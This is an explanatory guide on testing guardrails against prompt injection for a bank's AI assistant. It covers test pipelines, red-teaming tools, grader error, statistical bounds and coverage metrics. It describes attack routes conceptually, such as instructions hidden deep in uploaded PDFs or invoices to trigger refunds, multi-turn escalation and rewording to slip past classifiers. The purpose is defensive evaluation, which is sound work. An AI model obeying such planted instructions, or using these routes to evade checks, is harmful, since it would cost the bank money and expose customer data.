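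A test with short snippets gives the guardrail exactly the text that the team wrote, but in the deployed system it may get something else. When a customer uploads a PDF, software extracts the text first. It may lose the text inside images or cut off a long document. If the guardrail inspects the first 2,000 words and the model reads all of them, an instruction on page nine reaches only the model. Short snippets would never reveal this. Extraction can also help the guardrail, for instance by removing invisible characters that would have confused it.

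Similarly, a guardrail that checks each message separately may not flag any of six messages that together persuade the assistant to issue a refund. The team needs to know how much of the conversation the guardrail receives and test it with longer conversations.

Retrieved documents and tool results may not pass through the guardrail at all. If the team pastes a poisoned document into the guardrail's input and the guardrail flags it, the test shows that the guardrail can recognise the attack, but not that the document would reach the guardrail in normal use. A more realistic test puts the text where it would arrive in a real attack. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red-teaming AI systems, allows this. According to Microsoft's guide to the toolkit's architecture, the target of an attack can be a storage account that a model reads later. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes a similar utility,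 which writes poisoned copies of documents for testers to add to the system's knowledge base.

Messages in different languages can also take different routes. The bank might translate every message into English before the guardrail inspects it, or it might send Polish messages to a different guardrail. In either case, sending an untranslated Polish attack to the English guardrail would test something that never happens in production.

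Running the attacks through the whole pipeline covers all of these cases, but it can hide a weak guardrail if the model itself responds safely. The output guardrail is also tested on fewer answers than the number of attacks suggests. If the input guardrail blocks 270 of the 300 attacks, at most 30 answers reach the output guardrail, and most of those may be harmless.

So the team tests each guardrail alone, and then runs the attacks through a copy of the full system in which refunds go to a dummy ledger and every guardrail logs its verdict. For every attack, the bank needs to know whether the system blocked the prompt and whether the attack achieved its objective. Microsoft's guide gives both as examples of what a scorer in PyRIT can check.

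A team that follows published guidance closely might still run only half of this. OWASP (2025) announced a red-teaming guide that covers topics from flaws in the model to the integration of whole systems. Promptfoo's summary of OWASP's advice puts guardrails in the second of four phases, the full application in the third, and the live environment in the fourth. A bank that stopped after the second phase could truthfully report that it had tested its guardrail, even though it might never have tested a document that arrived the way customers' documents do.

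### Where the tools get their attacks

Few teams will write every test by hand. PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and MITRE's emulation playbooks can all help, but they get their attacks in very different ways.

Much of garak is a library of stored attacks. Its PromptInject probes, which come from a research framework of the same name, insert a command into an innocuous English request. The attack succeeds if the model repeats a set phrase. According to garak's documentation, even the part of the framework that garak includes amounts to thousands of requests, so the default run uses a selection. Other probes are dynamic or adaptive, meaning they build or change attacks during the run. But the probe list in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which covers a service that runs garak, includes several "cached" probes. These replay prompts that an automated, adaptive search found earlier, so they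 behave like a fixed test set.

PyRIT mostly provides components for testers to build their own attacks. The tester starts with a dataset of prompts or jailbreak templates and passes them through converters, which can translate a prompt into a Word document or rephrase it in 100 ways. Testers can stack converters, so a few seed prompts can produce a large test set. Microsoft's *PyRIT* also describes attacks that run over several turns, such as Crescendo, in which the conversation starts harmlessly and escalates. What PyRIT tests depends mostly on the seeds, converters and objectives that the bank chooses.

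Promptfoo uses models to write most of its attacks. It offers 157 plugins and describes each as a trained model that produces malicious inputs for a particular weakness. "Strategies" then rewrite those inputs, for example by wrapping them in known jailbreak templates. Some plugins suit the bank well, including one for abuse of refund policies and one for access to other users' data. Others replay published research datasets. The bank can also write its own plugin, with one instruction for generating attacks and another for grading the answers. Many plugins generate their attacks on Promptfoo's servers rather than through the tester's own model provider, so the bank should find out what information about its assistant is sent there.

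MITRE's playbooks are the least finished of the four and were still unreleased in May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter say the code uses Ansible, a common tool for automating servers, and lets the user choose which model to attack. MITRE's fact sheet on ATLAS mentions two earlier attempts, the 2023 plugins Arsenal and Almanac.

Three of the four tools have close ties to companies that also supply AI models or guardrails. NVIDIA maintains garak and makes NeMo Guardrails. Microsoft's red team builds PyRIT with outside contributors, and Microsoft (2025) has built the toolkit into a testing agent on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, though the tool remains open source. There is no evidence here that any company has biased its tool towards its own products, and anyone can inspect the open code. Still, a bank that buys a guardrail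 from one of these companies would benefit from adding tests from another source.

### What an OWASP or ATLAS tag means

A tag in a test report shows only that someone linked the test to a catalogue entry, not that OWASP or MITRE wrote the test, checked it or considered it sufficient.

Each garak probe has an attribute in its code that stores its classifications as tags, according to *garak* by AVID, an organisation that maintains a database of AI vulnerabilities. Garak's command reference shows that a tester can run every probe tagged "owasp:llm01" and group the results by OWASP entry. The report then has a line for prompt injection, which covers only the probes that the developers have written and tagged so far.

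In Promptfoo, "owasp:llm:01" is shorthand for a bundle of plugins. A separate setting controls which frameworks appear in the report. If the tester leaves it blank, Promptfoo includes every framework it supports. One set of attacks can therefore fill in tables for OWASP, ATLAS and the EU AI Act.

The link between a test and its ATLAS tag can be loose. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* maps its plugins to tactics and lists the one for indirect prompt injection under three: initial access, AI attack staging and exfiltration. A bank that ran only that plugin could put results in three rows of its report. For resource development, in which attackers acquire or build what they need for an attack, Promptfoo checks whether the assistant will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. Those checks may be sensible, but most attackers who prepare a poisoned invoice won't ask the bank's assistant for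 help. Promptfoo describes its full configuration as testing a system "against all MITRE ATLAS tactics", although it acknowledges that it has no direct checks for one of the 16, AI model access.

Tags also go out of date. Promptfoo's OWASP presets still follow the 2025 list, so "LLM06: passed" in its report refers to excessive agency, not unbounded consumption, which is sixth in the 2026 list. ZIRAN, another testing tool, handles this better because its *MITRE ATLAS Mapping* states that the tags follow the October 2025 release of ATLAS and that later releases of the tool will adopt later versions. Technique names change too. MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in 2025, so the bank's older reports may list the same technique under its former name.

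PyRIT leaves more of this work to the tester. Microsoft's architecture guide organises the toolkit by component, not by catalogue entry, so the bank may have to keep its own record of which attack belongs to which technique. Keeping that record takes effort, but the bank would know the reason for every label.

Suppose the bank runs garak's PromptInject probes and Promptfoo's bundle for LLM01, and both reports list a test of prompt injection. garak built its prompts from stored English templates, while models wrote most of Promptfoo's for that run. The two sets would share a prompt only by chance or because both tools drew on the same public collection. Giskard, a third tool, would add another set. Its *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)* lists role-play jailbreaks, samples from a public injection dataset, and attacks that forge the markers between conversation turns.

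The tools also define success differently. In the PromptInject probes, the model fails if it repeats the set phrase. An assistant could pass all of them and still issue a refund because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. Several of the phrases are violent, so a content classifier might block the attack for its violent wording without recognising the injection. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns that attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the choice of judge. If garak reports 4% and Promptfoo reports 20%, the bank can't tell from those figures which tool found the more serious problem.

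### Common construction errors

Mistakes in building a test often leave a pattern in the results, and the easiest to spot is a guardrail that appears to stop everything. For example, the test account's login may have expired, so every attack returned an error message that the scoring program counted as a block. garak records outputs it can't score separately, and for some of its tests a result of 0/0 means that the target never produced a usable reply. The bank can catch this kind of mistake by adding a few ordinary questions to every run and discarding any run in which the assistant doesn't answer them.

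If the guardrail lets through some of the first hundred attacks and then blocks all the rest, the team has probably triggered a limit on the number of messages per customer. Running the attacks in random order makes the limit easier to spot, because a change in the type of attack then won't explain why the blocking began.

An indirect injection test can show no successful attacks because the injected text never reached the model. This can happen when the team adds a poisoned document to the knowledge base but the search layer never retrieves it. To check, the team can put a harmless invented fact in the same document and ask the assistant about it. A similar mistake is possible in Promptfoo, where the tester has to specify which part of the prompt contains untrusted text. If the bank specifies the customer's name but forgets the uploaded document, the report will still show a test of indirect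 prompt injection, even though the document was not tested.

A guardrail sometimes reacts to an attack's payload rather than to the injection that carries it. If it blocks every variant that mentions violence but lets through most of those that politely ask for a refund, it has probably not recognised the injection. The team should test the same injection with several payloads, including mundane ones.

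The opposite error inflates the number of successful attacks. A careful assistant asked to summarise a poisoned document might warn the customer that the document contains a suspicious instruction and quote the line. A scorer that searches for the attacker's phrase would count this warning as a successful attack. garak has an option that removes a repeated prompt from the start of an answer, but it wouldn't remove a quotation from the middle.

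When all 25 variants of an implementation get the same verdict, the guardrail may be consistent, or the variants may be nearly identical. The scores help distinguish the two cases. If all 25 scores fall between 0.93 and 0.94, the variants are probably near-copies, and the team should write new ones before trusting the result.

A false positive rate of zero is also suspect if the legitimate inputs are all questions about opening hours. The guardrail will look accurate in the test, and the bank will learn only from customer complaints that it blocks the contract clause and the pasted email.

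## Scoring a test run

The guardrails' logged verdicts are enough to count bypasses. To count successful attacks, the team also needs the assistant's answers and the dummy ledger.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Refund attacks are the easiest to score, because the ledger either contains the forbidden refund or doesn't. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that wait for a later trigger, similarly counts an attack as successful only if the agent makes the specific harmful tool call and the call runs. The study also recorded every change to the agent's environment, but harmless tool calls cause changes too, so that count can exceed the number of successful attacks. The bank should therefore check the ledger for the refund that the attack asked for, not for any new entry.

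An attack that extracts an internal document leaves nothing in the ledger, so a grader (a person or a program) has to read the answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several automated graders. The crudest one searches for 37 refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if the answer contains none of them. At the bank, it could count "Please ask your branch about that" as a success. Another, OpenAI's moderation filter, would probably miss a leaked list of the assistant's tools, because nothing in the list is offensive or dangerous in itself.

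The other graders are language models with written instructions. One gives five safety scores from 0 to 10 and counts the attack as successful when their average is below 5. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), how well such graders resist manipulation depends heavily on both the model and the wording of its instructions. A report therefore needs to include both to identify the grader.

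An assistant can also avoid harm by failing to do its task. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when the agent had a clear and safe way to finish the task. It groups those refusals with abandoned tasks in a separate class, which makes up 12.5% of outcomes. When a customer uploads the removal firm's quotation, the best result is a summary that ignores the hidden line. A team that records only "no harm" can't distinguish this result from a refusal to read the quotation.

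### Errors in automated graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with people. The researchers attacked four open models and kept the answers that a grader called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these answers and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other graders then judged a balanced selection, on which guessing would be right half the time, and most did little better. One scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Taking a vote among graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

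These figures probably understate how well graders perform in an ordinary run. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to grade, and the selection had removed those cases. It had also removed any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how often graders overlook real harm.

False flags matter most when an attack gets many attempts. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request, had up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study. An attack usually counts as successful if the grader flags any one of its answers, and a few false flags are very likely among thousands of answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

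Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of grader error:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate. TPR is the share of successful attacks that the grader correctly counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose 6 of the bank's 300 attacks succeed, so α is 2%, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. On average, it will count 5.4 of the 6 successes correctly and 14.7 of the 294 failures as successes. The bank would report about 20 successes, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

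A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for α and remove the bias. It can't borrow the rates from another study, because they vary with the system under test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader wrongly flags 30% of failed attacks on the first system and 16% on the second, but also recognises more of the successes on the first. If the bank changed models and saw its rate fall from 60% to 46%, the new model might be no safer than the old one.

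With only 300 attacks, the bank can have someone read every answer. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. An automated grader becomes necessary when the bank repeats the test often. By then, the bank can use the human labels from the first run to measure how often the grader is wrong.

### Whether a wrong answer counts

Suppose a customer gets the assistant to explain how to commit check fraud, and the explanation sounds confident but is wrong. The labelling rules in *A Coin Flip for Safety* count the attack as a success because the model complied. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) would count it as a failure, because it requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use.

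The SEAV grader splits an answer into steps and checks each one by web search. It then works out which steps depend on others and whether they come in the right order. A language model combines the findings into a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a success.

Wu and colleagues tested SEAV on 154 answers from models that were deliberately answering incorrectly instead of refusing. A grader that checks correctness should reject them all. Five existing graders accepted between 57% and 96%, and SEAV accepted 42.2%. Nobody checked independently that every answer was wrong, so some of those acceptances may have been right.

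Another test used 137 how-to procedures and a broken version of each, in which at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT accepted 99.3% of the originals and 98.5% of the broken versions, so the order of the steps made almost no difference to its results. SEAV also accepted 99.3% of the originals, but only 38.7% of the broken versions.

SEAV seems to have an advantage only on answers that look right but are wrong. On 262 answers with clear human labels, SEAV was correct 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%.

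Wu and colleagues also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks:

| Dataset | Labelled successes | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 (0%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
| JBB | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |

These samples are small, and Wu and colleagues describe the rejections as disagreements with the original labels rather than proven errors. In their abstract, they call the results stable across the models they tried inside SEAV. That seems inconsistent with the test on deliberately wrong answers, in which SEAV accepted 18.2% with one model and 42.2% with another. SEAV also sometimes accepts instructions that are too vague to follow.

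The bank could reasonably record both outcomes for fraud questions. An assistant that explains fraud has broken the bank's policy even if the explanation is wrong, and its next explanation may be right. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, Wu and colleagues suggest counting any answer other than a refusal as a failure. They estimate that SEAV costs about $200 per 1,000 answers, so the bank's 300 would cost about $60.

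### Attacks that have lost their harmful request

Some scoring errors arise before grading, because a program that rewrites attacks sometimes removes the harmful request by accident. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports a 22% error rate for one stage of automatic rewriting on one dataset. If the guardrail correctly lets the now harmless prompt through, the team records a bypass, which inflates the bypass rate. If the model then gives a harmless answer, the team also records a failed attack, which lowers the attack success rate.

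*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test in which a program swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreaks until they no longer resembled the guardrail's stored examples or the program ran out of rounds. Of these, 16.1% passed the first stage of the guardrail, 3.3% also passed the second, and 1.4% produced harm. The original jailbreaks had produced harm 4.9% of the time. The paper suggests that the rewriting may have weakened the attacks, which is plausible. Someone who saw only the 1.4% might therefore overestimate how well the guardrail handles rewording.

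Some test prompts are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged whether answering ten prompts on forbidden political activity would break OpenAI's policy, and decided that it clearly would for one, might for seven, and clearly would not for two.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a check for this problem. A language model compares the original goal with the disguised prompt and rejects the prompt if any essential part of the goal is missing or unclear, even if the two share keywords. The bank should run this check before the test run, because afterwards it would be tempting to dismiss an embarrassing bypass as "not really an attack". *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), which tests defences against the OWASP list, takes a similar precaution. Its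 researchers fixed their set of paraphrased attacks before taking measurements, so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

### Runs without a usable result

In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, 509 of the 5,136 runs produced nothing the researchers could score. If 30 of the bank's 300 attacks time out and the guardrail stops the other 270, a scoring program that counts time-outs as blocks will report 0 bypasses in 300. Dropping the time-outs and reporting 0 in 270 is more honest but could still mislead, because long documents might cause time-outs and also be the ones that get past the guardrail. Until the team reruns those 30 attacks, the share of the 300 that get through could be anything from 0% to 10%.

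Sometimes a missing answer is a block. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an error message or an empty output as a refusal by the system. The four model providers in *BioSecBench-Refusal* all run their own filters, which can stop a request regardless of what the model would have done. The researchers recognised these blocks by the providers' standard messages and counted them separately from the model's own refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, keeps such runs in its totals but marks them. The bank should mark them too, because an attack stopped by its model provider is not evidence that the bank's guardrail works.

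The guardrail itself can also return nothing. In preliminary tests for *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, OpenAI's gpt-oss models often gave an empty response when asked to classify harmful material. If the bank's software treats an empty verdict as permission to continue, the attack goes through, and the team should count a bypass, because excluding the run as a technical fault would hide a real weakness.

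### What a clean run supports

Suppose that all 300 runs are valid and the guardrail stops every attack. The true bypass rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If the rate is *p* and the attacks are independent (the result of one says nothing about the next), the probability of stopping all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

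(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attacks, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bank's attacks are probably not independent. A guardrail may stop or miss all 25 variants of an implementation, depending on whether it detects the mechanism behind them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing a defence that rewrites each message several times and takes a vote. The rewrites of a given attack tended to all succeed or all fail. That experiment concerned models' answers, not guardrail verdicts, but it shows that rewording an attack can add little new information to a test.

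If the variants always succeed or fail together, the bank has only 12 independent observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the 300 attacks by 1 + 24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between variants of the same implementation:

| Correlation between variants (ρ) | Effective number of attacks | 95% upper bound on the bypass rate |
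|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a weak correlation more than triples the bound. The team can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every verdict was the same, so it should report both ends of the range. Writing more variants helps little if the correlation is high. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* also uses 300 attacks, but builds them from 60 templates with five paraphrases each. If the paraphrases of each template succeeded or failed together, a clean run on that set would give a bound of about 5%.

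These bounds hold only for attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. Even the 22% bound does not cover the 18 implementations that the team left out or the kinds of attack that it never listed.

### Repeated tries

Retrying makes even a 1% bypass rate dangerous. In 100 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The dishonest customer in the bank's threat model, with 30 tries a day, would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a 78% chance within five days.

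Even if its 300 attacks were independent, the bank can't rule out from a clean run that about 1% of attacks would succeed. At that rate, a patient attacker would probably get past the guardrail within 100 tries. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 100 tries would get through less than 5% of the time, the bank would need a clean run of about 5,800 independent attacks.

The calculation changes if the tries are not independent. Suppose one wording in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. The average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who repeats the same failed wording will never succeed, while one who tries all 100 wordings will. The bank therefore needs results for each attack as well as the average.

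Ignoring the number of tries can also make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one try. With 392 independent tries, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests.

### Security, efficiency and utility

The bank also has to measure what its protection costs. Wang and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. Security covers the bypass rate and the attack success rate, efficiency covers the added delay and the extra memory on the graphics processor, and utility is the false positive rate. They compared 13 guardrail set-ups against nine kinds of attack. These are some of the averages for Llama-3-8B:

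| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | not applicable |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% |
| WildGuard, on inputs | 14.3% | 35.2% |
| WildGuard, on outputs | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner, on inputs | 13.5% | 28.0% |
| GuardReasoner, on outputs | 14.1% | 14.1% |

SmoothLLM scrambles some characters in several copies of a message and takes a vote on the answers. More attacks succeeded with it than with no guardrail. For output guardrails, the bypass rate and the attack success rate are identical because Wang and colleagues count an output bypass only when the answer that gets through is harmful. GuardReasoner's 28.0% on inputs and 14.1% on outputs therefore measure different things, so the lower figure is not evidence that it works better on outputs.

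GuardReasoner applied to inputs had the lowest attack success rate, but used the most memory and was among the slowest because it reasons step by step before it decides. To measure utility, Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The highest false positive rate was 22.1%, from a version of the SelfDefend guardrail on the harmful-looking requests. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of the same requests when it checked only the input and less than 5% when it also checked the answer.

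No guardrail was best on every measure. Wang and colleagues combined the five measures into one score with equal weights, and the ranking shows why a bank shouldn't rely on such a score. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through well over half of the attacks on average. GuardReasoner on inputs came last, despite having the lowest attack success rate. Delay and memory together made up two-fifths of the score, and few banks would give memory that much weight.

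### False alarms in live traffic

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. The guardrail detects 95% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. That detection rate is quite possible even after a clean test if the variants were correlated.

| | Attacks | Legitimate messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail raises an alarm** | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
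| **Guardrail allows the message** | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. If the guardrail blocks every message that sets off an alarm, 999 legitimate messages are lost each day. If staff review the alarms instead, at two minutes each, the work takes about 36 hours a day, and they may start to dismiss alarms out of habit because most are false.

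This does not show up in the test. With 300 attacks and 300 legitimate messages, the same guardrail would produce 285 true alarms and 3 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The difference comes entirely from the base rate (the share of messages that are attacks), which is half in the test and one in 1,000 in live traffic.

Even if the guardrail caught all 100 attacks, still only about 9% of its alarms would be real attacks. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

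The bank therefore needs a precise estimate of the false positive rate, which takes many legitimate messages. If the guardrail wrongly blocks none of 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or 999 false alarms a day. If it wrongly blocks 10 of 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 500 to 1,800 false alarms a day. The messages should also resemble real traffic. A set of only angry demands and suspicious emails helps find weaknesses but will overstate the number of false alarms on an ordinary day.

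### What a result table must report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, check that the prompts are really harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The bank's table for its input guardrail needs at least the following:

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the guardrail and model, the threshold, and whether the test covered the guardrail alone or the full system |
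| Attacks | 300 attacks: 25 variants of each of 12 implementations, out of 30 listed, chosen for ease of building; the ATLAS version |
| Tries | One per attack |
| Bypasses | 0 of 300, with a separate count for each implementation |
| 95% upper bound | 1% if the variants are independent, 22% if they succeed or fail together |
| Successful attacks | Separate counts for the full system and for the model without the guardrail |
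| Runs without a result | The number, the cause, and how the team counted them |
| Grader | The ledger for refunds; for text, the grader's model and instructions, and its error rates in both directions against human labels |
| False positives | 10 of 1,000 legitimate messages, where those messages came from, and the expected number of false alarms a day |
| Delay | Average time added to each message |

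## What coverage a test programme can claim

The bank's managers will probably want one figure for how much of ATLAS the team has covered. Coverage is the share of a list that a team has tested, or that a defence detects. The figure depends on what is on the list and what counts as covering an item. Security teams often report coverage as a coloured matrix, which hides both choices.

### The green cell

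Each cell in a coloured matrix stands for a technique, and software turns the cell green once any test or rule is tagged with that technique. TeskaLabs' *MITRE Coverage* does this for ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. *MITRE Coverage* counts detection rules, which search activity logs and raise an alert when they find a match. A technique with no rule stays grey, one rule turns it green, and more rules make the green darker.

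A dark green cell can mean that a company has ten good rules or ten near-copies of one, and it stays green if a rule stops working. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that Conifers, a security company, assessed 14,652 detections and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention. Some contained conditions that could never be true, and others searched logs that no longer arrived, but dashboards showed all of them as deployed. Conifers has an interest in the result because it argues for using AI to close such gaps. Its 47% also includes duplicated and noisy rules as well as ones that never fire.

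Companies now sell the same kind of map for AI systems. UltraViolet Cyber offers a scorecard for ATLAS alongside its ATT&CK one, according to Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026). In one customer trial, the company found that adding rules could raise coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 techniques. UltraViolet checks that a rule can fire on the customer's data, which is better than counting tags. But a count of techniques still can't show how many variants of each technique the rules would catch.

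### What ATT&CK coverage has measured

ATT&CK has been in use longer than ATLAS, so there is better evidence about what its coverage figures mean. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the October 2022 rules of three commercial products that look for attacks on computers such as laptops and servers. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques, of which Carbon Black's rules covered 55%, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. Sigma, a public collection of rules from many contributors, covered 79%.

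The vendors themselves rated many of the rules behind those figures as low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to follow up alerts from those rules. When Virkud and colleagues counted only high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black had no comparable risk score.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read the techniques' descriptions to work out why. For 21 techniques, they found no effective way to detect the attack, often because ordinary activity looks the same. Another 13 are aimed at systems that these products do not monitor, and eight take place on systems that the targeted company does not own, as when an attacker studies its social media pages. A vendor could claim coverage of those techniques only by writing rules that rarely work, so a product with higher coverage might be worse. The count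 of 21 may be different today, because MITRE replaced ATT&CK's detection notes with more structured guidance in October 2025.

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors use the same labels for the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, the products shared 37 of 296 labels.

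Some of that disagreement is reasonable, since a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But vendors also disagreed when their rules detected the same behaviour. One Windows command would set off a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label their rules Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk uses Command and Scripting Interpreter and Create or Modify System Process. All of these labels are defensible, but products with the same ability would have different green cells on a coloured matrix.

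Readers often misinterpret coverage figures. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers interpret 90% coverage as "90% secure". MITRE warns users against treating the ATT&CK matrix as a bingo card, but marketing can encourage them to do so. CrowdStrike, for example, advertises "perfect coverage" in MITRE's 2025 evaluation. That result applies only to the scenarios tested, but a buyer could easily take it to mean all of ATT&CK.

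### Counting implementations

The bank's team has already divided its techniques into implementations, an idea that comes from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) uses the example of a Windows scheduled task, an instruction to run a program at a set time. An attacker can create one by typing a command, running a PowerShell script, loading a definition from a file, or directly editing the Windows registry (the database of system settings). Each route achieves the same result through different activity, so a rule that detects one may miss the others. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer reports the implementation coverage as 2/8, whereas a coloured matrix would show the technique as plain green.

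In simulated attacks, block rates can differ greatly between implementations. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives results from Picus Labs for Mimikatz, a tool that steals credentials from Windows. Defences blocked it 94% of the time when it read credentials from the best-known place in memory, 17% when it used other places in memory, and 3% when it read the registry. A team that tested only the first method would have had good reason to mark the technique as covered. Even the 94% applies only to a single known build of Mimikatz, and an attacker can alter the program without changing what it does.

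SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) makes a similar point about rules, comparing one that depends on details of a particular tool with one that depends on the behaviour. If a tester's only sample is that tool, both rules can fire, and the tester can't tell which would still fire on a different tool.

The Center therefore measures the quality of a detection as well as its breadth. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter the signal that a rule relies on. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) sets out five levels:

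| Level | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings |
| 3 | A tool that is already on the system |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some implementations of the technique |
| 5 | Behaviour at the core of the technique |

A file name is an example of a short-lived value, because an attacker can change it in seconds.

Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A robust signal can have low precision. An attacker who wants a scheduled task has to create one, but administrators create them too. Cunningham (2026) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable signs are not enough to show intent, and recommends adding context, such as what happened before and after. A precise signal can also be fragile. A file name that only one piece of malware uses is convincing evidence, but the attacker can change it.

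The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. Its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes from them that ATT&CK tags alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. The Center has also built a calculator that reads Sigma rules and works out their implementation coverage, robustness and precision.

Implementation coverage also has limits. The Center drew its list of implementations from examples in ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, and used a language model to sort the material. The 8 in 2/8 counts only the implementations on that list, and an attacker may know others. The calculator also works from the text of the rules, so it can determine which logs a rule needs but not whether those logs are still arriving. Logs that had stopped arriving were one of the faults that Conifers found.

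### Where the comparison with guardrails breaks down

MITRE designed this measure for ATT&CK techniques and Windows logs. The bank can use the same idea, because a green cell for prompt injection might also be based on one plain typed instruction. The numbers mean less for a guardrail, though, mainly because there is no natural list of the ways to phrase an attack.

Windows offers a limited number of ways to create a scheduled task, because each must use functions that Microsoft built. Researchers can study those functions and list the ways, and although they may miss one, the total is definite. Requests to an AI model, however, can be reworded endlessly, and no standard defines which rewordings count as different attacks. A red team that reports its coverage as a percentage therefore partly chooses the total it divides by.

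That choice changes the bank's coverage figure even though the 300 attacks its team ran stay the same. The team has tested 12 of the 30 implementations on its list, or 40%. One of the untested entries is for injections in another language. Replacing it with ten entries, one per language, would lengthen the list to 39 and lower coverage to 31%. Merging the entries for visible and hidden text in documents, both of which the team has tested, would make coverage 11 of 29, or 38%.

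A guardrail's verdicts are also harder to predict than a rule's. An analyst can read a Sigma rule to see whether it checks the registry, but nobody can read a trained classifier that way, so the bank has to infer from tests what the guardrail detects. It may stop some variants of an implementation and miss others. Suppose that in a later run the guardrail stops all 25 variants of nine implementations, but only 20 of 25 for each of the other three. The team has still tested 12 of 30 implementations. It could say that the guardrail detects 12 of 30 if stopping most variants is enough, or 9 of 30 if one miss disqualifies an implementation. The team should set that cut-off before the run and report tested and detected coverage separately.

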